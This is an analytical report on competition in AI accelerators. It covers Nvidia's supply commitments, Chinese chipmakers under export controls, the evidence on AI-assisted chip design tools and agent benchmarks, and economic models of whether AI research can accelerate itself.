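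Nvidia also uses its credit to secure sites. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will be the tenant. In exchange, the campus will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. The campus will supply about 4.25 gigawatts to computing equipment, and Nvidia has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts. OpenAI can still install Jalapeño elsewhere, but this deal excludes rivals more than a large memory order does, because it reserves power for Nvidia's chips regardless of their efficiency.

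### A better chip with a small allotment

Suppose the world's packaging lines can handle 10 million accelerators a year. The leader has reserved capacity for 7 million, its established rivals for 2.8 million, and an entrant for 200,000. The entrant's chip is 1.5 times as fast as everyone else's and costs the same to make.

Every buyer would prefer the entrant's chip, but the entrant can sell only 200,000 of them. Those chips provide as much computing power as 300,000 ordinary chips, so the entrant's share of the computing power sold that year is 3% (0.3 million ÷ 10.1 million). If AI helps it double the chip's speed, its share rises to just under 6%. To supply as much computing power as the leader, it would need a chip 35 times as fast as an ordinary one.

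These numbers understate the entrant's position because the entrant can make more money from each place on the packaging line. If the leader's chip sells for $30,000, the entrant's should sell for about $45,000. At a manufacturing cost of $6,400 each, the entrant earns $38,600 per chip and the leader earns $23,600. The entrant could therefore outbid the leader by up to $15,000 for each place. If TSMC auctioned its capacity each month, the entrant would soon win most of it.

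Suppliers mostly reserve capacity years ahead for customers they know and want to keep, rather than auctioning it. In this example, the leader's contracts and the entrant's lack of cash and reputation protect the leader more than the shortage itself does. That protection weakens as the contracts expire, provided the entrant survives until then and its chip is still better.

### Huawei and Cambricon

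China is close to a test case for the fourth position. Its chip designers are capable, its AI developers badly want accelerators, and the US government has removed the strongest competitor from the Chinese market.

The United States began requiring export licences for Nvidia's A100 and H100 in August 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker versions for China, which the US government restricted in October 2023 and April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chips made for China were around 15% of Nvidia's sales while it was allowed to export them. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's licensed sales of older Hopper chips to China were less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

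Other controls limit what Chinese companies can make. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, has never had a licence to ship one to China. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to print its finest layers with older machines in several passes, and each extra pass adds cost and spoils some of the dies. Since December 2024 the United States has also restricted sales of HBM to China. Huawei got around some of these controls for a while. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies from TSMC through intermediaries.

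Production estimates for the two companies are uncertain, and the most detailed ones are plans reported in 2025:

- Huawei, which had about 3% of sales in late 2025, planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, Bloomberg reported in September 2025. Even if each one matched an H100, that is what Nvidia sold in less than three weeks at the end of 2025.

- Cambricon planned to make about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times as many as the year before, according to a Bloomberg report of December 2025. The same report said that only about a fifth of the dies for its best chips worked. A designer with that yield needs three wafers to get as many good dies as a rival with a 60% yield gets from one.

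- The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, Koh reports. Huawei rates the 950 series at about half an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so this large project would equal about two and a half days of Nvidia's sales in late 2025.

Memory may limit Huawei even more than wafers do. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce enough HBM in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Huawei has since announced its own memory. Design seems to limit the company less, since Koh also reports that Huawei is bringing forward its 2027 chips by several months.

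A protected market and good designers have not been enough to fill the gap that Nvidia left in China, which is strong evidence that manufacturing can hold back a capable designer. The evidence is weaker for entrants elsewhere, because governments shut Huawei out of TSMC, whereas a Californian start-up only has to outbid other customers or wait longer for capacity. Huawei's chips are also less efficient than Nvidia's and have less mature software, so they might have sold more slowly even with unlimited supply.

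### Why a shortage may not protect the leader

Google is the best counterexample. It needs the same wafers, memory and packaging as Nvidia, yet Broadcom's estimated TPU shipments rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, during the shortage and despite Nvidia's commitments. But Google is rich, and Broadcom has been a large TSMC customer for years. The example shows that Nvidia can't keep out another very large company, but a small one might still be unable to get enough supply.

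TSMC and the memory makers also have reasons to want several large customers. A supplier that sold nearly all its output to Nvidia would have to accept Nvidia's prices when demand fell, and would suffer badly if Nvidia's next chip failed. Giving 5% of its capacity to a promising rival helps protect against both risks, and during a shortage it costs the supplier almost nothing because someone will buy the output anyway.

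A shortage also sends the leader's customers elsewhere. Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal year ending in January 2027 should be about $424 billion, so on the August forecasts it would have had to turn away orders worth about $127 billion the following year, almost four times AMD's annual rate of data-centre revenue. A buyer who can't get Nvidia's chips has good reason to pay for the software work needed to switch, and may not come back. But a rival can win these orders only if it has chips to deliver, and most rivals depend on the same few suppliers.

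Some designers avoid the scarce parts. Groq, a start-up, designed its first AI chip without HBM or advanced packaging, and GlobalFoundries made it on an older process. The chip was very fast for a single user but had little memory, so running a large model took hundreds of chips. Nvidia has since licensed Groq's technology and now sells a system based on it. AI design tools may produce more such designs, but a leader with enough cash can buy access to a good alternative, as Nvidia did.

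Capacity will grow too, though perhaps no faster than demand. If demand falls short, Nvidia's commitments will become a burden, and the company warns investors that it may be unable to reduce them. It has already had this problem on a smaller scale. When the US government restricted the H20, a chip made for China, in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase obligations it no longer needed. A similar loss on even 25% of its $390 billion in commitments would exceed what it earned in its latest quarter.

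### Where the competition inquiries stand

Regulators are interested in how Nvidia decides which customers to serve first. In 2024 the chief executive of Groq told the *Wall Street Journal* that buyers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if they also bought from rivals. Nvidia has said it allocates supply fairly.

In August 2026, the inquiries in the United States and the European Union were still at the stage of requests for information, which are not accusations. NVIDIA reported "broad requests" from regulators in both places, and in Britain, South Korea and China, about its GPU sales, allocation of supply, investments in AI developers, and agreements with customers and suppliers.

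French officials searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and Reuters reported in July 2024 that the country's competition authority was preparing charges. Nvidia's latest account is narrower, saying that the authority is questioning whether gaming and data-centre GPUs are separate types of product. Nvidia mentions this mainly because the answer could affect export controls on its gaming chips. The answer could also matter for a competition case, since Nvidia's market power depends on which products count as substitutes.

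China has gone furthest, but over a different issue. In September 2025 its regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions China set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Nvidia had sold weaker chips in China to comply with US export controls, and the regulator called this unfair discrimination against Chinese customers. In August 2026 Nvidia still described the finding as preliminary, and said it could face fines or restrictions on its networking business.

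A regulator could bar Nvidia from punishing customers who buy from rivals, or from demanding exclusive use of a site in exchange for a guarantee. That would help AMD and Google more than it would help a newcomer with no reserved capacity, because no ruling can increase the supply of memory in the short run.

### Whether the barrier depends on AI

Nvidia can use its cash to reserve factory capacity whether people or AI design the chips, so in that sense the barrier doesn't depend on AI-assisted design or automated research. It still depends on the AI boom, since Kress attributes much of the memory shortage to building AI data centres.

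The barrier could still reinforce itself, because Nvidia uses cash from sales to reserve manufacturing capacity, which allows it to sell more chips. This hasn't shown up in its market share so far. In 2026, its supply commitments rose sharply, but its share of AI computing power stayed flat or fell slightly. Most of the capacity it reserved that year won't produce chips until 2027 or later, so the effect may still appear.

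Cheaper chip design would make manufacturing capacity matter more by increasing the number of companies competing for it. If AI lets fifty companies design good accelerators where ten could before, all fifty will need wafers and memory, and more of the industry's profit will go to TSMC and the memory makers. AI can also fit more chips on each wafer by shrinking their circuits, but for Jalapeño the gain would probably have been only about 5%.

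Automated AI research could do much more, because better algorithms get more work out of existing chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year algorithms have improved at least threefold, while computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold and spending on hardware 2.5-fold. A threefold improvement in algorithms is like adding 20 million chips for a company that has 10 million, and 200,000 for one that has 100,000. If both companies have the same algorithms, the larger one keeps its hundredfold lead in effective computing power.

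If spending on AI hardware grew more slowly, the factories would probably catch up with demand within two or three years. Any company with a good design could then have it made, and Nvidia would still have to pay for much of the capacity it had reserved.

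## How much of chip design AI can do

A company needs a design before it can use factory capacity, and AI now helps at every stage of producing one, with uneven results. AI lays out parts of a chip in hours, though perhaps no better than the best older software. It also finds smaller versions of circuits that engineers had already optimised. When designing small accelerators, AI agents write code that passes its tests about half the time, but they usually fail to take a chip all the way from specification to finished layout.

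### How AlphaChip arranges a block

Engineers divide a large chip into blocks and lay out each one separately. A block can contain hundreds of macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of standard cells. The position of the macros matters a lot because it largely determines how far signals have to travel. Engineers used to spend weeks or months arranging the macros.

Google's AlphaChip treats the task as a game. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2021:

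1. A neural network reads the list of components and the connections between them.
2. It places the macros on a grid, one at a time.
3. A conventional program fills in the standard cells.
4. The system scores the finished arrangement.

score = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion is high where too many wires run through the same space, and density is high where components are packed close together. The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density count toward the score. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, so the network becomes more likely to repeat placements that led to good scores. It cannot try every placement, because there are more than 10^2,500 ways to place 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 squares.

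Google first trained the network on 20 TPU blocks, so that it started each new block with some experience. The *Nature* paper reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in power, speed and area. In 2024 Google published figures for chips it had put into production, comparing AlphaChip's layouts with those of its own engineers:

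| TPU generation | Blocks AlphaChip laid out | Average reduction in wire length |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | 10 | 3.2% |
| v5p | 15 | 4.5% |
| Trillium | 25 | 6.2% |

Shorter wires save power and let signals arrive sooner. But a 6% reduction in wire length doesn't make a chip 6% faster, because signals also spend time in the logic and the memory.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* credits AlphaChip with cutting this step from months to hours. The critics mostly accept that software can place macros in hours, but they question whether AlphaChip does it better than older programs.

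Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published the most detailed test of AlphaChip in 2023. They rebuilt the parts missing from Google's public code and ran the system on designs that anyone can download. They compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. Simulated annealing generally achieved better scores than AlphaChip, and a commercial program from Cadence generally produced better final layouts.

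Kahng's group also found that AlphaChip's score predicted the quality of the finished block poorly. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this problem is common in the field. Researchers use quick intermediate measures because the full design process takes so long, but these measures often predict the final design's power, performance and area poorly.

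In a 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked at Synopsys, criticized the *Nature* paper more broadly. One of his main complaints was that Google's evidence came from private TPU blocks, so outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied the same year in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They said that Kahng's group had skipped the pre-training that lets AlphaChip learn from earlier blocks, used 26 machines to collect experience where Google used 512, used 8 GPUs where Google used 16, and stopped training too early. Kahng's group had a reasonable excuse for skipping the pre-training, because Google hadn't yet released a pre-trained model. *Nature* investigated Google's original paper and let it stand, with an addendum on the method.

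Google has used AlphaChip in several TPUs, which is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are fit for manufacture but weaker evidence that Cadence's program would have done worse on the same blocks. Public evidence on how the two compare is hard to get, partly because licences for design software often forbid customers from publishing comparisons.

The dispute also affects who benefits. A newcomer can buy layout software as good as Google's if the critics are right, but if Google is right, a company that pre-trains on its own blocks gains an advantage that grows with every chip. The rise from 3.2% to 6.2% fits Google's account, although the blocks differed between generations and Google may also have improved the method. Google has since released a model trained on TPU blocks, so this advantage isn't entirely private.

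### Shrinking circuits that already exist

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. It scores each version with an automatic test, and the models then revise the best ones. Google applied it to the code for a heavily optimised TPU circuit that helps multiply matrices, and AlphaEvolve removed bits that the circuit didn't need. Google's engineers confirmed that the smaller circuit still gave correct results and included the change in a forthcoming TPU.

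Google's paper reports that the ordinary synthesis software independently found the same saving later in the process, so the manufactured chip may have gained little or nothing. Still, the example shows that a language model can make a correct improvement to a circuit that experts had already refined. OpenAI's circuit savings in Jalapeño were similar but larger.

Nvidia started earlier, with adders, the circuits that sum two numbers. An adder has to pass carries from one digit to the next, and engineers can arrange the logic for this in an enormous number of ways. Nvidia's PrefixRL adds or removes one piece of the adder at a time. After each change, a program builds the circuit, and PrefixRL receives a reward if the circuit is smaller or faster. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, an account of a public conversation in March 2026 between Dean and Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reports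 that PrefixRL's 64-bit adder takes up 25% less area than one from standard design software. Dally called the resulting circuits "bizarre". Nvidia said in 2022 that its Hopper generation of GPUs contained nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits.

If adders and similar circuits filled 5% of a die, making them 25% smaller would shrink the die by only 1.25%.

Nvidia has saved labour as well as space. Each time it adopts a new manufacturing process, it has to redesign 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells. Its NVCell system starts with rough layouts from a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the best candidates. A second program then fixes violations of the foundry's rules, such as wires that are too close together. Dally said this work used to take eight engineers about ten months, and now takes one GPU one night.

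That saves 80 engineer-months, which would be only a third of 1% of the labour on a project with 1,000 engineers working for two years. The ten months may matter more than the labour, because engineers can't finish a chip's layout until its cells are ready.

### Nvidia's private models and agents

Verification takes longer than any other stage, according to Dally, and engineers spend much of their day finding information about old designs. Nvidia built a language model called ChipNeMo to help with this in 2023. The company further trained the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 on internal documents, including the design code of every GPU it had made. ChipNeMo answers engineers' questions, writes short programs for design software and summarises bug reports.

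These models matched or beat a general-purpose model five times their size on a range of such tasks. A later version with 70 billion parameters beat OpenAI's GPT-4 at answering questions and writing design scripts. This is some of the clearest evidence that private records help, since Nvidia compared models with and without training on them. But the tasks concerned Nvidia's own chips, so they favoured a model trained on Nvidia's documents. The comparison is also old, and a current general model that can search the same documents might do as well without special training.

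Nvidia's newer systems are agents that also operate design software. VerilogCoder traces a wrong signal back through a circuit to find the faulty line of code, and DRC-Coder reads a foundry's layout rules and writes programs that check them (NVIDIA). In July 2026 Nvidia extended its toolkit so that agents can also call fast physics solvers (SiliconANGLE). Tim Costa, who runs Nvidia's computational engineering business, told journalists that the aim was to speed up "the full engineering loop, not isolated tools".

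Dally would like to ask a model to design a new GPU and go skiing for a couple of days while it works, but he described that as a distant goal. His caution carries some weight because he leads about 300 researchers, has access to Nvidia's private models, and works for a company that profits from enthusiasm about AI.

### Writing the code for a small accelerator

AI agents had nearly solved the easiest chip-design benchmark, VerilogEval v2, by the start of 2025. It consists of 156 short problems, each of which requires writing a small piece of circuit code. ChipAgents (2025), a start-up that sells design agents, announced the best result at the time, 152 correct answers (97.4%).

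*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a much larger job, writing the code for an accelerator that runs a language model of up to roughly 4 billion parameters. Some of the finished designs are tens of thousands of lines long. The agents made 9,136 attempts in all, using two OpenAI models (Sol 5.6 and Astra 6) and two Anthropic models (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5).

Such an accelerator is hard to check because it stores information from one token to the next. Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which a memory saves a result twice because the next part of the circuit is briefly busy. The stored data is wrong from the second step, but the accelerator doesn't output a wrong token until the sixth, so a test that checked only the first five tokens would miss the fault.

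On the main set of tasks, between 48% and 61% of each agent's attempts produced a design that passed every test. Each success cost 24 to 31 hours of agent time, including the time spent on failures. Two kinds of help made a large difference:

- On four of the models, agents that started with a working accelerator and adapted it succeeded in 58% of attempts. Agents that started with little more than the interfaces between parts succeeded in 34%.
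- In a separate comparison, agents succeeded in 77% of attempts when the tests told them exactly where the stored data first went wrong. When they could see only that the output was wrong, they succeeded in 38%.

Nvidia and Google have plenty of working accelerators to adapt. A newcomer can start with an open-source one, such as NVDLA, a small design Nvidia released in 2017, but open-source accelerators are usually simpler or older. For the second kind of help, someone must first write an exact software version of everything the chip should store.

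Passing the tests didn't guarantee a correct design. Wang and colleagues ran 69 passing designs on new input sequences for the same number of steps. The designs handled 96% of the sequences correctly, but 45 of the 69 failed at least one. Many of the failures appeared when memory responded slowly or when the chip restarted after doing some work, both of which happen all the time in a data centre.

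The agents also started with correct designs and tried to make them at least 5% faster without increasing their area by more than 2%. They succeeded in 569 of 1,536 attempts, and the typical successful design was 12 to 17% faster. In 571 attempts, they ended without a correct design.

A company could tolerate that failure rate, because it can discard a broken design and keep the original. It could also run many attempts and choose the best result, if its tests could identify it. This favours companies with a lot of computing power, but only up to a point. When Wang and colleagues gave agents three attempts at the same task, the results differed in 26 of 64 cases. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 60%, the results would have differed in about 46. Some tasks are consistently too hard for a particular agent, so repeating them achieves little.

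Time also limited the agents. One full round of checking took 162 minutes for a fairly small accelerator, so an agent with 12 hours could complete only four rounds. In about a quarter of the attempts on the main tasks, the agent ran out of time or another allowance before submitting anything. Faster checking would help both people and agents, which supports the case for Nvidia's work on its processors.

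These accelerators are far from competing with a B200. The reference design for the 0.8-billion-parameter model produces four tokens a second on an FPGA, and the agents didn't have to lay out a chip for manufacture.

### From a specification to a finished layout

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia and ChipAgents released a benchmark that covers the entire design process. The best agent, which ran on Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. This is almost certainly Build-A-Chip-Bench, which ChipAgents published that month. According to Wang and colleagues, an agent starts with a description of the work that a chip has to do, chooses an architecture and continues through physical design to a finished layout. The benchmark scores the layout's power, performance and area, so a score of 16.6% doesn't necessarily mean that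 the agent completed one chip in six.

ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, said the benchmark was harder than existing ones because it covers the full process, according to *英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*, a Chinese news summary from 华尔街见闻. He wouldn't say whether Nvidia was an investor or a customer. ChipAgents has a commercial interest in the results because it sells agents to chip companies and has raised about $134 million to develop them, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*.

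A later benchmark with no obvious link to a vendor, *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026), also found that agents usually fail. It had six agents design 24 digital and 9 analogue circuits, from specification to layout. Independent programs checked how each circuit worked and whether its layout was valid. Across 396 runs, the agents produced an acceptable design in 25.0% of the digital runs and 35.2% of the analogue runs.

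| Work | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short pieces of circuit code | January 2025 | 97.4% correct for the best agent |
| Code for a small accelerator | November 2026 | 48 to 61% of attempts accepted |
| Digital circuits, specification to layout | November 2026 | 25.0% of runs acceptable |
| Chips, workload description to layout | October 2026 | Best score 16.6% |

The benchmarks use different measures, so the exact gaps mean little, but agents clearly do worse as the work covers more stages. A change that makes a circuit faster on paper can make its wires too long, and the agent has to notice this and go back. Wong found that agents often overlooked such interactions, lost good designs they had already produced, and failed to repair faults they had correctly diagnosed. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), which tested 11 models on 353 physical-design tasks, found that they understood the concepts much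 better than they used the software.

Some of this weakness may be fairly easy to fix. NovaSilicon, a start-up in Shanghai, gave its own agents methods that experienced chip designers use. The agents scored 57.97 at arranging the blocks of a digital chip, about 1.9 times the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to 机器之心's Chinese technology article *自研Agent两场实测均分超过GPT-6，NovaSilicon首提CDK，Fabless之后是Designless？* (2026). Their lead on analogue layout was only 9%. Both results come from NovaSilicon's own papers, so they may be biased in its favour. Still, they suggest that a small company can get a lot more out of AI by adding expert knowledge, without a famous chipmaker's archive.

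### Redwood and other chips designed by AI

Architect Labs' AI system designed Redwood from a written specification in under two weeks, which seems at first to contradict these low scores. Architect Labs (2026) says in *Redwood* that the system produced a performance model, the circuit code, test environments, formal proofs, the firmware and the kernels. This breadth is impressive because it includes the checks and the software as well as the circuit.

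Redwood is meant mainly for robots and other low-power devices, but Architect Labs says a customer could also build it into a larger data-centre chip or make it as a separate die, R&D World reports. So far it runs only on an FPGA, whose wires and logic already exist, so the AI didn't have to produce the layout a foundry needs.

Redwood's rivals are improving in the meantime. Nvidia plans to release the Jetson Orin Nano 2 in the first half of 2027 and says it will use 40% less power than the current module for the same performance, or about 1.7 times the performance per watt. If Architect Labs measured Redwood's projected 3.4-fold advantage against the current module, its advantage over the new one would be about twofold.

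The start-up Verkor gave an AI agent a 219-word specification, and the agent designed a complete processor. The processor was roughly as capable as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011, but Verkor tested it only in simulation.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person used consumer AI products to go from an empty folder to tape-out in five weeks of evenings and weekends. The chip went onto a shared manufacturing run, as university projects did in 1979. The design came with mathematical proofs about each layer of the system. Such proofs used to take expert teams years. A chip for a shared run is tiny compared with a data-centre accelerator, so the project is stronger evidence about access to chip design than about competition with Nvidia.

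### Whether AI will choose the architecture

In the projects above, people usually chose the overall architecture. Karthikeyan Sankaralingam, of Nvidia's research division, thinks AI will soon take over that job too. His paper *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) predicts that by about April 2028, architecture research by people alone will be as obsolete as playing chess against a computer. He estimates that a well-funded company seriously considers only 50 to 100 fundamentally different designs for each generation of chip.

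His proposed system would consider 10,000 designs a week. It would discard most with quick reasoning, test the rest with increasingly detailed simulations, and send one or two towards production. He expects this to cut the architecture stage from ten months or more to less than ten weeks.

Sankaralingam tested whether AI models could solve the problems posed in 95 recent papers about computer architecture. One model read the first three pages of each paper and wrote down the problem without the solution. A second model proposed five solutions to each problem, and a third compared them with the original paper. Of the 475 proposals, 232 used the same mechanism as the human researchers, and another 239 used a different one that the third model judged workable. Sankaralingam calls this a 95% success rate, although 471 out of 475 is 99%. Elsewhere in his paper, he gives much lower counts for a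 smaller set of runs.

The result is striking but probably overstates what AI can do alone. A model judged the proposals, and nobody built them. Human researchers had also picked problems that were worth solving and could be solved. Sankaralingam accepts that humans chose the problems well and argues that finding good problems is now the scarce skill.

He also gives an example of a problem that people were slow to spot. Chip companies kept selling one design for both prefill and decode, the two phases of running a language model, when separate hardware could have increased output 1.8 to 2.5 times. But OpenAI deliberately uses Jalapeño for both phases, so the best design isn't obvious even in hindsight.

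Sankaralingam wants to find such problems automatically by feeding the system performance data from chips in use. He calls this data "the true moat", because rivals can copy an architecture after it ships. This would favour the company with the most chips running, probably Nvidia, but Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft may be able to learn as much from Nvidia's chips as Nvidia does. Most of those chips run in cloud companies' data centres, and these four companies collect performance data of their own.

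### How much sooner a finished chip arrives

Faster design shortens only part of the wait for a new chip. Suppose a chip takes 24 months from first plans to volume production, with 12 months for design and 12 for manufacturing, testing and installation. If AI makes design four times faster, design takes 3 months and the full cycle takes 15, so the company gets its chip only 1.6 times faster (24/15).

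| Speed of design work | Design | Everything else | Full cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 1.0 |
| 2 times faster | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 1.33 |
| 4 times faster | 3 months | 12 months | 15 months | 1.6 |
| 10 times faster | 1.2 months | 12 months | 13.2 months | 1.8 |
| Instant | 0 months | 12 months | 12 months | 2.0 |

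A fourfold speed-up of all the design work is optimistic, though some vendors claim more. In *Accelerating Design Verification with AI Agents*, a slide presentation, ChipAgents claims to save about 80% of development time, which would make the work about five times faster. Its figures imply that verification makes up 55% of the work and agents cut it by 90%. If agents cut verification by only 45% and the other savings held, the whole job would be about 2.3 times faster. In the example, the full cycle would then take a little over 17 months.

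Mistakes could cancel much of the gain. If AI finishes the design in 3 months but misses a bug, and the corrected chip takes another 5 months to make, the cycle is 20 months and the speed-up falls to 1.2. Sequoia Capital cites reports from August 2024 that a delay of several months to Nvidia's Blackwell could cost more than $10 billion in revenue. A chip company will therefore probably use some of the time AI saves for extra checking.

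Each Nvidia chip takes longer than a year to develop, but the company can release one every year because it works on several generations at once. Faster design therefore wouldn't necessarily lead to more frequent releases. Nvidia could instead start each chip later, with a better idea of which AI models customers will be running.

### Private data or tools that anyone can buy

Most of the gains backed by good evidence came from methods that other companies can copy. PrefixRL and NVCell learn by trying layouts and checking them against a simulator or the foundry's rules, so they don't depend on an archive of old designs. Nvidia has published how both work. AlphaEvolve used Gemini models that Google also offered to customers, and programmers released open-source imitations of the system within weeks. The agents in AIChipBench ran on commercial models. A rival would still need skilled engineers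 and a lot of computing power to repeat the work on its own chips.

Private data helped most in ChipNeMo, and probably in AlphaChip. In both cases the data was most useful for each company's own next product, so it gives Nvidia little protection against AMD or Google, which have their own. Working code may be the most valuable part of such data, since agents did much better when they had an existing accelerator to adapt.

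Private AI models have contributed less to chip design so far than publicly available ones. OpenAI began its work on Jalapeño with a public model, and Anthropic's commercial Fable 5.1 came top in the Nvidia and ChipAgents benchmark. Private models could contribute more if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer.

Even then, the fixed part of the cycle would limit the advantage. Suppose a leader's private tools speed up its design work fourfold, while a rival's purchased tools double the speed of its own. If each company starts a generation only after finishing the last, the cycle times in the table give the leader 4.8 generations in six years and the rival 4. If they start level and each generation doubles performance, the leader's chip ends up 1.7 times as good as the rival's (2^0.8). That is a valuable lead, but it disappears if the rival can buy equally good tools a few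 years later and catches up on the missed generation.

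## When a lead in research grows and when it shrinks

A company gains ground on its rival for as long as its private design tools are better. Its lead reinforces itself only if being ahead keeps the tools better. People often confuse whether a lead reinforces itself with whether AI makes progress accelerate, but the two questions can have different answers.

Suppose a leader's chips are 1.5 times as good as a rival's. In the first year the leader improves its chips by 50% and the rival by 60%. In the second year the leader improves them by 100% and the rival by 120%. Both companies' progress speeds up, yet the lead falls from 1.5 to 1.41 and then to 1.28. A lead can also grow while progress slows. If the leader's annual improvement drops from 20% to 10% and the rival's from 10% to 2%, the lead grows from 1.5 to about 1.76 over the two years.

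### The Jones model

Most recent work on acceleration builds on a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, the growth rate of a technology depends on how much research goes into it and how advanced it already is:

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the best chip's performance per dollar, and L is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder each advance makes the next one. If β is 1, a technology whose level has doubled grows half as fast with the same number of researchers.

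When β is above zero, a constant research effort produces slower and slower growth, and steady growth requires more and more researchers. Progress accelerates by itself only if β is negative, which means each discovery makes the next one easier.

AI could change this even if β stays positive, because better technology would also supply better researchers. Let C be the capability of the AI that helps with the research:

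growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β) × C^θ, where C = A^κ

Here θ is the percentage by which progress speeds up when AI capability rises by 1%, and κ is the percentage by which capability rises when A rises by 1%. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a growth rate of L^λ × A^(θκ − β). Progress accelerates without extra human effort if θκ is greater than β.

### Whether AI research already accelerates by itself

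Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a general form of this condition and try to put numbers on it. They call the result self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

The return to research can be estimated by comparing how fast the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind it grow. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. AI capability can be measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 6.5.

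There is almost no direct evidence on the remaining quantity, the effect of AI on research effort. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, the condition holds if one more point of capability raises effective research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

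Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% per point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The best Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

The true average is probably lower. Engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their work is only part of research. If researchers account for a third of the cost, as in one estimate for training AI models, making them four times as productive multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

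But an average can hide a recent rise. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the latest gains would be 19% per point, well over the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. These numbers therefore make self-sustaining acceleration in AI algorithms look unlikely, but don't rule it out.

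This calibration covers only AI algorithms, and the paper leaves hardware to future work. The threshold for chips could be much lower. Forethought's historical figure is that computing per dollar doubled five times for each doubling of hardware research, which implies a return of about 5 instead of 1. If cheaper computing improves AI as much as better algorithms do, one point of capability would have to raise hardware research effort by only about 3% (1 ÷ (5 × 6.5)). But the historical figure counts laboratories and equipment, which AI can't replace, as well as people.

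Software and hardware research can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the Jones model to several kinds of research. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. Such growth would not by itself determine which chip company gained most.

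### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a closely related threshold by another route. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

The gain a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise later research productivity. The fraction χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 10%, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 8% harder. The reproduction number is then about 0.6, and the effect dies out over successive development cycles. If 90% of the gain survived, the number would be about 1.1 and the effect would grow.

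In the Jones model's notation, this is roughly θκ ÷ β. The 9% estimate implies a value slightly under 0.6 for AI algorithms.

Rapid progress doesn't show that a company's reproduction number is above 1. A company that doubles its research budget moves faster, but in Burtsev's basic model its reproduction number stays the same. A company whose number has just passed 1 may look ordinary for some time.

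Burtsev also models several laboratories that learn from each other. In one scenario, three closed laboratories share little. The leader starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1, the others start below it, and the gaps between them slowly widen. In another, three open laboratories are each below 1 on their own but share enough to exceed 1 together. The open group goes from human-level to far stronger AI in 2.8 years with 20% less effort than the closed group, which takes 6.1 years. He chose these parameters for illustration, so the years aren't forecasts.

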